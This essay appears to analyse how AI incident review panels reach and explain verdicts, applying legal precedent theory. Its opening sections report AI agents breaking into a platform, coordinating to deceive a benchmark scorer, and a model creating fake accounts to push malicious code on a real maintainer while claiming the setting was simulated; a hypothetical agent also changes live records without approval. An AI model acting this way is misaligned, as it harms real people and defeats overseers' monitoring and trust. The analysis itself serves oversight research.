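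AISI used a language model as a monitor to read each run and decide whether the agent had cheated. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and they describe the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every successful instance of cheating it reported, but warns that its tool may have missed others. Human review therefore did more to prevent wrongful accusations of models than to protect the public from wrongful clearances. A run that the tool did not flag was in effect cleared without a stated reason.

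### Three investigations of real incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices over six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. In his summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had shared an unauthorized message board, and that agents had worked together for days to trick a benchmark's scorer into accepting cheats.

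The investigators wanted to understand how the agents behaved and why, which didn't require a rule about what agents may do. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones. A later panel could learn from the investigation that agents coordinated and tried to deceive a scorer, but it would need its own standard to judge how serious this was. OpenAI had also defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators mostly kept to those dates. A company can influence the findings by setting the dates, even if it doesn't edit the report.

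Later that month, AISI had its own incident during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The code was never accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI reported in August that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Nine of those 10 runs involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

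AISI called the actions "unsanctioned", which Anthropic defines as going beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, but nobody had fully spelled out that scope. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. According to Cyber Daily, AISI later said it had not been clear "such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. AISI also accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

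*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's October report, partly supplies the missing rule. The researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the project's maintainer was real, collected 15 kinds of bad argument from models' answers, and explained what was wrong with each. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 took a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers objected that human developers commonly use such assistants. In about a third of its answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This is circular, because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

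These replies work like short reasoned rulings, and several would apply to other incidents. An agent that has run out of permitted options cannot infer that the remaining one is permitted. It also cannot infer that a person is a permitted target from their absence on a list of forbidden ones, because, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out, nobody would think to list an unrelated stranger. Mythos 5 argued from such an omission in fewer than 1 per cent of its answers, but a person defending an agent before a review panel might well do the same.

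Anthropic, which built the model, published its own assessment on the same day in October as AISI's findings. It called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is stronger than "unsanctioned". The phrase gives a reason, dishonesty, as well as a verdict. A later panel can conclude from it that deceiving a real person counts heavily against an agent, but not how much deception is severe or whether a single fake account that nobody relied on would qualify.

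### Whether the agent's beliefs matter

Charging a model with dishonesty is awkward if it thought the people it was deceiving were characters in an exercise. In August, according to Axios, AISI was unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Anthropic had faced the same problem in July, when it disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. It judged them closer to operational failures because the models appeared to think their targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, writing that it had relied too much on what the model said it believed. It now considered the reasoning biased and some of the conduct reckless.

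The July verdict implied the principle that an honest mistake about the setting largely excuses an agent. In its reversal, Anthropic mainly changed its mind about the facts, deciding that the mistake was less honest than it had thought. It did not clearly reject the principle.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested the excuse. They replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise or that the internet was real. After about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and cause harm. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. If a false belief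 had caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should have stopped it much sooner.

That is good evidence against the excuse for Mythos 5, but not for every model. Anthropic found that in one of the earlier incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. A panel that ignored what the models believed would treat them alike, although a clearer instruction would probably have helped a lot with Opus 4.7 and much less with Mythos 5.

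AISI's researchers propose that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model says it is in a simulation. They argue that such statements prove little, since models make them without good grounds and sometimes make them in real use. The rule is practical because a panel can apply it without first finding out what a model believes. It also guards against automated judges accepting such statements. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

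One objection is that the model is sometimes right that it is in a simulation. In 89 per cent of AISI's simulated runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it would treat a real stranger. AISI's researchers acknowledge this and left the model out of their main replay results. They still counted its attacks in a broader test because they considered them outside the task in any case. Their rule is therefore a firmer basis for judging whether the conduct was a violation than for judging how dangerous the model is.

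### Deciding the next incident

The most explicit line in any of this work comes from the broader test, in which Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and sorted their conduct into five stages. The first two stages, which include investigating an outside target, have no effects beyond the exercise, but the stages from the third on, where the model creates a fake identity, do. A panel could adopt the rule that an agent may look at an outsider's systems but not act on them.

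Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 per cent of runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8 per cent, so its violation rate more than triples if the panel counts creating the identity as a violation, rather than only the attempted delivery. Both figures may be too low, since the model ran out of working memory in most runs. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, classified the conduct, so decisions about borderline runs rested largely on an AI judge from one of the companies under review.

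Mythos 5 reached the delivery stage in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The Opus result is hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. AISI's researchers say they can't tell whether the models had improved or had recognized the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement with Anthropic, which in September had attributed at least part of the improvement in biased reasoning to changes in training. A panel would need to settle that disagreement before relying on the Opus result.

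Anthropic's September assessment rates the severity of three of the earlier incidents in a colour-coded table, from green to red. The company calls the ratings subjective, and the entries do not cover the same things for each model. The third entry for Opus 4.7 concerns whether it checked its authorization, while for the other two models it concerns what researchers found by examining their internal workings. The text is more useful to a later panel than the colours. In it, Anthropic counts several facts as limiting the severity: a single model acted alone, stayed on its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. By those factors, the OpenAI incident was worse, because many agents coordinated and tried to deceive a scorer. Anthropic does not say how much weight it gives each factor.

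If another agent attacked a stranger during a test, the verdict would be fairly clear under these standards taken together. They are less helpful with the invented billing agent, which had valid credentials and changed its own company's records. Whether the merge was "in scope" depends on whether a request to explain a wrong total includes permission to correct it, and none of AISI's 15 replies addresses that. Anthropic's entry on Opus 4.7 comes closer, because Anthropic faults the model there for not checking whether it was authorized, and the billing agent didn't check either. But Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 a yellow for attacking another company, and readers can't work out from that what colour the merge deserves.

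## Why panels agree on verdicts and leave out the principle

Anthropic's severity table gives colours without the weights behind them. A panel may leave out the weights simply because its members don't share any. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the result an incompletely theorized agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argued that judges who disagree about fundamental questions can still agree on who should win a case and on a narrow explanation for it, and that they move to something more particular when an abstraction divides them.

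Sunstein used the example of endangered species in lectures the year before, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). Some people want to protect them out of a duty to nature, some because ecosystems depend on them, and others because an obscure species may yield a medicine. All of them can support the same law. People can also agree on a principle but disagree about how it applies, as when people who agree that murder is wrong disagree about abortion. Members of an AI panel might likewise agree that an agent must stay within its task but disagree about whether the billing agent did. Writing down a broad principle would only postpone that argument until the next case.

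Judges have many cases and little time, and they have to keep working together. They are more likely to join a ruling if they don't have to endorse a colleague's theory of equality. Sunstein also thinks judges show respect by not attacking other people's deepest commitments when the case doesn't require it. He quotes Stephen Breyer, who served on the US Sentencing Commission before becoming a Supreme Court justice. Asked why the commission had relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments, Breyer said "we couldn't", because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions.

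Sunstein's defence of leaving out theory doesn't easily extend to a panel that writes only "acceptable", which needs some further justification. He writes that judges almost always offer reasons and leave unexplained only the full account of the right or the good behind them. A panel that agreed on "acceptable, because the company could have undone the change from the backup" would have reached an incompletely theorized agreement, since one member could accept that reason out of concern for the customers and another out of concern for the company's costs.

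### The National Commission

The best-known example is a US National Commission that Congress set up in the mid-1970s to say when scientists could experiment on people, including young children and prisoners. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. One observer reportedly predicted "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote".

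The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with the Commission, reports in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that its members came close to agreement on almost every recommendation as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with easier ones. They disagreed only when they asked which principles justified the result and, in Toulmin's words, "could not agree why they agreed". The Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones.

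Toulmin concluded from this that general principles could hardly have supported the members' judgements, since the members were surer of their judgements about, say, consent for research on five-year-olds than of any general principle. Appealing to principles even did some damage, he thought, by making the Commission look more divided than it was. But Toulmin contrasts particular judgements with whole moral traditions, and there is a lot between the two. A Catholic and a humanist could both accept the rule that researchers should not expose a child to serious risk for no benefit to the child, and that rule belongs to neither tradition.

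Albert Jonsen, who was a Catholic priest when he served on the Commission, broadly supports Toulmin's account. He wrote in *The Birth of the Belmont Report* that the commissioners "believed, as principalists, they worked as casuists", meaning that they believed in starting from principles but in practice reasoned from case to case.

The Commission did explain its recommendations, however. In *Albert Jonsen*, a 2004 interview for the US health department's oral history, Jonsen says it produced 15 very long reports, each with fairly long chapters on why the members had reached their recommendations. Congress had also told the Commission to identify basic ethical principles, and the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who contributed to that work, writes that it struggled with them from 1974 to 1978. The members held a four-day retreat about halfway through and then spent two years on drafts. The resulting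 Belmont Report names three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

The Belmont Report does not say which of its principles takes priority when they conflict, though Jonsen thinks a careful reader can tell that respect for persons comes first. People who disagree about priorities can all sign an unranked list. But Jonsen also worried that telling researchers to balance several principles invites the less scrupulous to find exceptions that suit them. A developer who reads that a panel "weighed several factors" could do the same.

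The Commission is good evidence that people can agree in detail without shared foundations, at least as recalled by two insiders who favoured working that way. It is poor evidence for one-word verdicts, and it also had four years to recommend rules for whole classes of research, whereas an incident panel usually has one log to review. Most of the recommendations became federal regulations, which seem to have guided reviewers more than the principles did. When Jonsen spoke to members of research review boards in Portland in the late 1990s, many knew the regulations but nothing about Belmont.

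### When a majority rejects every ground

Sometimes a panel can't state a ground for its verdict because no ground has a majority. Suppose the billing panel has agreed that conduct is acceptable if it was authorised or harmless. Member A thinks the agent's credentials gave it authority, but counts the risk to live customer records as a harm. Member B thinks credentials only show what an agent can do, but sees no harm because the company lost nothing. Member C thinks the conduct was neither authorised nor harmless. The panel therefore finds the conduct acceptable by two votes to one, although only one member accepts each ground.

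| | Authorised? | Harmless? | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Member C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The panel clears the agent by two votes to one. If the members had voted on the two grounds first and then applied their rule, they would have condemned it without anyone changing their mind. C is outvoted on the verdict, although a majority agrees with C on each ground.

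Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed this problem in appeal courts in the 1980s and 1990s, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered a group that must judge two propositions and a third that combines them, as "authorised or harmless" does, and they set four conditions for its procedure:

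- It must work for any consistent set of views the members may hold.
- It must give every member equal weight.
- It must settle every proposition in the same way, using only the members' views on that proposition.
- It must always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

No procedure meets all four conditions. A panel that votes only on the result gives up completeness, since it takes no position on the grounds. A panel that votes on the grounds and derives the result from them gives up the third condition, and may announce a verdict that most of its members reject. A panel that lets the chair's view of the grounds prevail gives up equal weight among members. An unexplained verdict is therefore one of the few ways a divided panel can avoid contradicting itself in public.

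How often this would happen depends on how members' views are related. If each of three members were as likely to accept as to reject each ground, independently of everything else, one clearance in nine would lack a ground that a majority accepted. With five members it would be about one in six. Members of a real panel talk to each other and have read the same policies, so the true rate is probably lower.

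When a majority of the US Supreme Court agrees on a result but not on the reasons for it, the holding is the position of those who agreed with the result on the narrowest grounds. The Court stated this rule in *Marks v. United States* (1977), where it had to work out what an earlier obscenity decision had established. No opinion in that earlier case had the support of five justices. Three justices had protected any material with some redeeming social value, and others who voted for the same result would have protected more. The Court therefore treated the view of the three as the law.

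In *King v. Palmer* (1991), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. concluded that the *Marks* rule works only where one opinion is a logical subset of a broader one. For example, if one panel member would clear any reversible change and a second would clear reversible changes only by agents with valid credentials, the second view is narrower, and the first member would accept every clearance it produces. Neither A's ground nor B's, however, fits inside the other. Both would clear conduct that was authorised and harmless, but a later panel that took this as the holding could not explain the original verdict, because A thought the merge was harmful and B thought it was unauthorised.

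The panel could still record that one member relied on authority and another on the absence of harm, and that neither persuaded any other member. A developer reading this would learn that both grounds are shaky, and would do well to ask for approval next time. But the panel would have to admit that it is divided. Members who want their own rationale to become the rule may also start to bargain or vote strategically. Sunstein mentions this problem but leaves it to others.

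### What a reason commits a panel to

Even a unanimous panel may hesitate to give its reason, because a reason commits it on cases it hasn't seen yet. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), Schauer likens this commitment to a promise and argues that every reason carries it, since a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. "Acceptable, because this agent merged these records on this day" only repeats the decision. A reason has to mention something that other cases could share, such as a backup. A panel that wants to decide only the case in front of it therefore has a motive to leave its reason out.

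This caution makes some sense. The facts of the case at hand tend to look more typical than they are, as Sherwin argues in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), and a judge's wish to be fair to the people in the room makes the distortion worse. The billing panel would naturally think about restoring records, since everything at risk was in a database. But if the next agent corrects the same records and immediately sends the customers new invoices, the company can't unsend them, so its ability to restore the records would be a bad reason to clear that agent.

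A body can also give a reason and say openly that it isn't a complete rule. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), the California Supreme Court had to decide whether a mother who had watched a car kill her daughter could sue the driver for the shock. The court held that such claims depend on whether the driver could reasonably have foreseen the emotional injury, but, as Stevens (2020) notes in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, it argued that nobody could state a fixed rule for when an injury was foreseeable. Later courts knew what to consider but not where to draw the line, and this caused trouble for two decades, until the same court replaced the open test with firm requirements in 1989. An AI panel could start in the same way, provided that somebody later tightens the test.

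### Urgent decisions and lock-in

Amy Coney Barrett, a US Supreme Court justice, has defended short or unexplained orders in urgent matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026), the Court decides about 50 to 80 fully argued cases a year and issues thousands of other orders, many without explanation. The contested ones are rulings on emergency applications, often about whether a government policy may operate while the courts consider whether it is legal.

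Justice Barrett said in an interview that "when you write a lot, there is a lock-in effect" (Inskeep, 2025, *Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett defends court's work on emergency rulings*). She was concerned that the justices might be writing with too little information, before lower courts had worked through the question. Justice Kavanaugh has described the same risk as "making a snap judgment and putting it in writing" (The Washington Times, 2025).

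AI companies face such decisions, for example when a panel must decide overnight whether to leave an agent running. Although the July verdict that Anthropic later withdrew could serve as a warning against explaining too soon, outsiders could see what had gone wrong only because Anthropic had published its reason. With only the verdict, they would have known that the company had changed its mind but not why.

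Leaving out the principle doesn't keep every question open either. An emergency order may be the last ruling that matters in a case, because the election may be over, or the government may have deported the person, before a full hearing. Lower courts also have to work with these orders, whether or not they give reasons, and Judge Allison Burroughs complained that they "have not been models of clarity". In an AI company, an agent that a panel clears for one night may still be running months later because nobody scheduled another review.

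Barrett thinks other concerns can outweigh the risk of lock-in. In the Supreme Court's *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), the majority temporarily sided with parents who objected to California's policy of not telling them about a child's gender transition at school unless the child consents. The Court explained its order, and Barrett wrote separately that judges in urgent cases have to weigh the risk of committing themselves too early against the "transparency cost of saying too little". She favoured explanation here, partly because the lower court had misunderstood a recent precedent and partly because the dissenters had asked how the parents' claim could survive the Court's 2022 abortion ruling. Justice Kagan, who has criticised unexplained orders, objected in dissent that the Court had acted on inadequate briefing and without oral argument, and that its terse opinion was meant to settle the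 dispute for good.

Barrett answered that the Court had only found the parents "likely" to succeed. An AI panel could likewise mark its reason as provisional and set a date to revisit it. The lock-in argument justifies withholding a reason only while a decision is urgent. The billing panel met after the event, with a full log and no continuing danger, so the argument doesn't justify its silence.

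### Workload, secrecy and liability

Writing reasons takes time, but how much this matters depends on the kind of review. If Microsoft spent half a day explaining each of its 450 or so Sensitive Uses reviews in a year, that would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly one full-time employee. That seems reasonable for decisions about patients and prisoners. Spending half a day on each of the 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's competition would be absurd, so those verdicts have to follow a rule written in advance.

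Secrecy is mainly a reason not to publish an explanation, since a panel can write one for its successors without releasing it. But a leak or a lawsuit could still expose a written explanation, so liability is also a concern.

A panel might write that it will accept unapproved changes to live data if a recent backup exists. If an agent later makes such a change and a customer suffers a loss, the customer's lawyer can use that sentence to argue that the company foresaw the risk and chose to run it. A verdict of "acceptable" with no stated principle is much less useful to the lawyer. Reasons for a refusal seldom create this problem, because a refused project rarely hurts anyone. Panels that fear liability would therefore tend to explain their refusals but not their approvals. Many administrative rules produce the same pattern for other reasons.

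A company's own lawyers might still prefer a written reason, because showing that the company took reasonable care requires showing what it considered, and a one-word verdict is weak evidence of that. Leaving out the reason helps the company most when the reason was bad. How much any of this influences AI panels is a guess, since a company that omits its reasons on legal advice is unlikely to say so.

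### Whether sound judgement needs principles

In all of these explanations, the missing principle is a loss that may be worth accepting. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that it has to be a loss. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defends moral particularism, the view that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on moral principles.

The argument rests on Dancy's view that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count against it in another. If an object looks red to me, I normally have reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, a recent backup usually counts in an agent's favour, but it would count against the agent if the agent had made it by copying the customer records to an outside server. A panel that had judged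 an earlier case well would then have something to retract only if it had also written "backups favour the agent".

The usual reply is to add conditions to the principle, for example that a backup counts in the agent's favour if the agent broke no rule in making it. Dancy answers that nothing guarantees the list of conditions will ever end. Critics point out that it might, and that some complicated principle could describe how reasons vary with context. The dispute is still open, and panels have to rule before it is settled.

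An institution may need stated principles even if a wise individual can do without them. Brad Hooker argued in 2000 that people would find it hard to trust a thoroughgoing particularist, who decides each case without general principles, because they couldn't predict what that person would do. Toulmin's history of Roman law suggests that the need for rules arises as an institution grows. For about three hundred years, Rome's priests, the pontiffs, judged disputes without citing rules or giving reasons. The city was small, its people shared ideas of fairness, and they trusted the pontiffs. As the number of cases grew, Rome brought in junior judges who did not have that trust, and it needed rules to keep their decisions consistent. Law schools also needed rules to teach, and the empire's officials needed rules to apply.

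AI panels look much more like later Rome. Their members change, most of the people affected have never heard of them, and developers in many countries have to predict what they will accept. Asking panels to treat like cases alike would not solve the problem. As Schauer points out in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, the maxim is nearly empty without a substantive test of likeness. A panel that compares two database incidents must already have some idea of whether the backup or the permission makes them alike. Caputo, who uses Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy to think about AI alignment, describes a judge who works from past cases and then gives reasons that inform later decisions.

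Toulmin told the Roman story to warn against too much faith in rules. The lecture describes a disabled woman in the United States who ran a telephone answering service from her bed because her benefits did not cover rent and food. When the benefits office learned of the income, it cut her payments and ordered her to repay some of the money she had received. She later killed herself. A television reporter said there should be a rule to prevent such things, and Toulmin thought it significant that the reporter had not asked for officials to have discretion to bend the existing rules.

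A panel can allow for that and still make rules, because it doesn't have to believe its rules are moral truths. Sunstein notes that people can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without much of a theory of punishment. In the same way, the billing panel could require agents to get approval before they change live data, simply because developers need to know what to build. It could let later panels make exceptions and ask them to write down why. A particularist could accept that arrangement, and so could members who agree on little else.

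## What a later panel can take from an unexplained verdict

A later panel that opens the billing file finds only the log and the word "acceptable". In 1930 the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart published a method for getting a principle out of a record like this. Lawyers call that principle the ratio decidendi, the part of a court's reasoning that was needed for the result and that later courts must follow. Most lawyers look for it in the judge's arguments, but *What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) recounts Goodhart's observation that many judges argue very little or not at all. He therefore looked for the ratio in the outcome and the material facts, meaning the facts that mattered to the judge. If these did not bind later courts, a court could decide a second case with identical facts the other way.

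When a court gave no opinion, Goodhart counted every fact in the record as material unless it was irrelevant on its face. A panel applying this rule to the billing log would ignore the agent's name and the day of the week. It would treat as material the valid credentials, the recent backup, the live database, the missing approval and the successful repair, and conclude that an agent may do the same thing when all of these facts recur. That inference is safe, but later incidents will seldom match all of them.

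The billing panel also left later panels to decide which facts were material. The figure of 4,000 records looks irrelevant to a reviewer who cares about permission, but relevant to one who cares about how much could have gone wrong. They would take different principles from the same log, and both could claim to be following the first panel. Lücke considers Goodhart's theory the best account of the ratio so far, but still finds the words "material" and "facts" ambiguous. "Facts" could mean the actual events, which a later court compares with new ones by analogy, or classes of events such as "changes to live data", from which it deduces an answer. Lücke prefers the first reading, which suits an unexplained verdict because the panel has not named a class.

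### The result model and the reason model

*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins 2026) sets out two formal models of what a precedent requires, both developed by the philosopher John Horty. Both models describe cases by their factors, which are features that favour one side or the other. A case consists of the factors present (X), the reason the decision-maker gave (R), and the outcome. The reason is some or all of the factors that favour the winner.

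The result model relies only on the facts and outcome of the old case, not on the reason for the decision, which is why Mullins links it to Goodhart. A new case must come out the same way only if it is at least as strong for the side that won. This means it has every factor that favoured the winner in the old case, and no factor against the winner that the old case lacked.

In the reason model, a decision also creates a priority ordering. The panel ranked its stated reason, R, above all the opposing factors in the case combined. Let U be any set of factors from the old case that weighed against the winner, and let V be any set of factors for the winner that includes all of R. The panel has then ranked U below V, written U < V.

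A set of cases is inconsistent if it yields both U < V and V < U for some pair. A later panel may reach any verdict for any reason, provided the set stays consistent. If every reason it could give for one verdict would create a contradiction, it must reach the opposite verdict.

Both models assume, without giving a reason, that the panel should want to be consistent with its predecessors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people argue from precedent in many institutions besides courts, but that there is no consensus on the rational basis for doing so.

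### The database case in both models

Suppose the engineer in the billing case had approved the merge. Human approval (h) and a reversible change (r) then favour clearance, and a live system (l) counts against it. The panel clears the agent.

In the next case, an agent has approval to change a live system, but nothing in the file shows that the company can reverse the change. The factors in this case are h and l. Under the result model, the old verdict does not bind the panel, because without r the case for clearance is weaker. The panel may clear the agent or condemn it.

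If the first panel had stated h as its reason, it would have ranked {l} below {h}. The second panel could cite only l against its agent, and condemning the agent on that ground would rank {h} below {l}. That would contradict the first decision, so the second panel would have to clear the agent.

If a later case also involves data loss (d), its factors are h, l and d. The first panel never weighed approval against data loss, so the later panel may distinguish the old case and condemn the agent. Its reason has to include d, because l alone has already lost to h. If it cites d alone, it adds {h} < {d} to the ordering, and a third panel would have to condemn in any case of an approved change with data loss and nothing else in the agent's favour. If it cites d and l together, it adds only {h} < {d, l}, and the third panel would have to condemn only if the system was also live.

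| Factors in the new case | After an unexplained clearance | After a clearance with approval as the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval, reversible, live system | Must clear | Must clear |
| Approval, reversible, test copy | Must clear | Must clear |
| Approval, live system | Free to choose | Must clear |
| Reversible, live system | Free to choose | Free to choose |
| Approval, live system, data loss | Free to choose | Free to choose, but can condemn only by citing the loss |

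The original billing case, a reversible change to a live system made without approval, is in the fourth row. If the first panel cleared the approved merge, that doesn't settle the billing case, even if the panel gave approval as its reason. If it had cited reversibility instead, the later panel would have to clear the original billing agent but could decide the case in the third row either way.

An unexplained verdict could rest on approval, reversibility, or both. Only the cases in the top two rows are cleared under all three readings. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which the reason consists of every factor on the winning side. A panel that applies the result model to an unexplained verdict therefore assumes the least that its predecessors can have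 meant.

### Missing factors and matters of degree

The forced clearance in the third row may seem wrong. Most reviewers would hold it against an agent that nobody could undo its change. If the panel listed irreversibility as a separate factor, it could distinguish the first case even under the reason model. Mullins considers this way of handling missing factors and thinks it works only in some cases. In a trade secrets dispute, bribing the plaintiff's employee counts against the defendant, but not having bribed anyone does not count in the defendant's favour. A decision-maker may also lack information. For example, a log may not mention a backup that existed. Panels would have to decide for each factor whether its absence is neutral.

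Many factors are also matters of degree. In *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, Bench-Capon (2021) gives the example of a company claiming that it had a trade secret. Strong security measures help the claim, a lack of measures hurts it, and anything in the middle may be neutral. Reversibility is similar. An instant rollback favours the agent, permanent loss counts against it, and the 30-hour outage at PocketOS falls between them. Two panels could agree on the whole priority ordering and still disagree about whether r was present.

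### Why unexplained verdicts bind so little

With three factors, it is fairly easy to find a new case that an old verdict governs. But CATO, a computer system for arguing trade secret cases, uses 26 factors, thirteen for each side, which allow 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million. Bench-Capon concludes that under the result model it is "all too easy" to escape a precedent by pointing to a factor that differs.

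As a rough estimate, if each of the 26 factors were equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the others, an unexplained verdict would govern about one new case in 1,800. On these assumptions, a file as large as that of Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme, which has about 1,900 submissions, would contain on average one verdict that settled any given new case. A verdict whose stated reason was a single factor would govern about one new case in 84. Real cases resemble each other more than random ones do, so both rates are probably too low. The comparison fits Bench-Capon's view that stated reasons reduce the problem but fall far short of solving it.

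Bench-Capon illustrates the benefit of reasons with a 1987 Alabama decision that protected the recipe for a cocktail called Lynchburg Lemonade. The owner had taken security measures and the drink was unique, but others could easily copy it. Bench-Capon asks whether the decision helps a plaintiff who also took security measures but whose product is not unique and can be reverse engineered. The result alone does not help, because the drink's uniqueness may have been decisive. But the court did not mention uniqueness when it explained why an easily copied recipe could still be a trade secret, so Bench-Capon infers that the security measures were enough.

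The two cases also differ in how the defendant got the information, through a breach of confidence in one and a bribe in the other. Bench-Capon proposes comparing cases one issue at a time, and he sets this difference aside because it has no bearing on whether the information was secret. In his breakdown of trade secrets law, no issue depends on more than five considerations, so at most 32 cases would settle any one issue. Fewer than 150 well-chosen precedents would settle all the issues, even without stated reasons.

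AI panels could copy this with little effort. Instead of one "acceptable", the billing panel could record one-word answers to whether the agent had authority, whether the company could undo the change, and whether anyone suffered harm. A later panel could then rely on the answer about authority even if the harm in its own case was different. Bench-Capon's total assumes settled law and clear-cut factors, which he admits is optimistic. A divided panel could also face the doctrinal paradox, in which the majority's answers to the separate questions imply a different verdict from the one most members support.

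### Contradictions that nobody can prove

It is also hard to show that unexplained verdicts contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) describes two trade secret rulings that do. In both cases, the plaintiff had taken security measures and competitors could reverse-engineer the product. One plaintiff won despite having disclosed the secret to outsiders. The other lost despite having disclosed nothing and being the victim of deception. The conflict is plain even without opinions because the losing plaintiff had the stronger case on every point where the two differed.

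If that plaintiff had taken no security measures, each case would have been stronger than the other in some respect, and nobody could have shown a contradiction from the results. When many factors matter, most pairs of cases are like this, so an auditor who compares a panel's unexplained verdicts will find few provable contradictions, even if the panel decided at random.

Sometimes two opposite verdicts both seem to govern a new case. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) proves that, under the result model, this can happen only if the two verdicts already contradicted each other. Common-law courts resolve such conflicts by rank and date, preferring the more recent decision of the higher court. They may also disregard a ruling by judges who did not know of a binding precedent. If a company's review panels all had equal rank, it could use only the dates, and two panels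 that sat in the same week probably could not have read each other's files.

### Narrowing a stated reason afterwards

A stated reason constrains later panels only if they don't rewrite it. Mullins imagines a court ruling that an airline discriminated by refusing a passenger's dog. The court's stated reason is that the dog was an assistance animal, but the dog also happened to be on a leash. A later court that doesn't want to allow unleashed dogs on planes can reread the first decision as depending on both facts. Real courts do this too. An old English doctrine made workers, not their employer, liable for injuries to fellow employees. The House of Lords avoided it by confining earlier precedents to employees engaged in the same activity.

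In the database example, the second panel could declare that the first had really relied on approval and reversibility together. It would then be free to condemn its own agent. Mullins proves that if later courts may narrow every earlier case this way, the reason model collapses into the result model, and the stated reasons add nothing. The outcomes would still bind a panel in the cases in the top two rows of the table, however far it narrowed the reasons.

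Mullins treats narrowing an old reason as a limited form of overruling, which needs its own justification. A panel that distinguishes a case adds to the priority ordering by ranking factors that nobody had ranked before, whereas a panel that narrows an old reason removes something from it. Mullins also thinks that later courts' treatment of a decision makes some readings of it hard to avoid. That helps less in a company where nobody has cited the earlier ruling yet. The company could instead require panels to state openly when they narrow an old reason, so that developers who relied on the broader version find out.

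### The advantage of a narrow ruling

A precedent that binds few later cases also does little damage if it is wrong. Suppose the first panel gave too much weight to the engineer's approval. If it stated approval as its reason, later panels would have to clear all approved changes to live systems, even irreversible ones, unless they cited a new factor or overruled the first panel. An unexplained verdict would commit them only to clearing approved changes that were also reversible. On the rough figures above, a mistaken reason would govern about twenty times as many new cases as a mistaken verdict with no stated reason.

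This is an advantage for a panel ruling on an unfamiliar kind of agent, but only if later reviewers read the old verdict as narrowly as the result model does. A Microsoft Champ in a hurry who finds an old clearance for a roughly similar product may well follow it without listing the factors.

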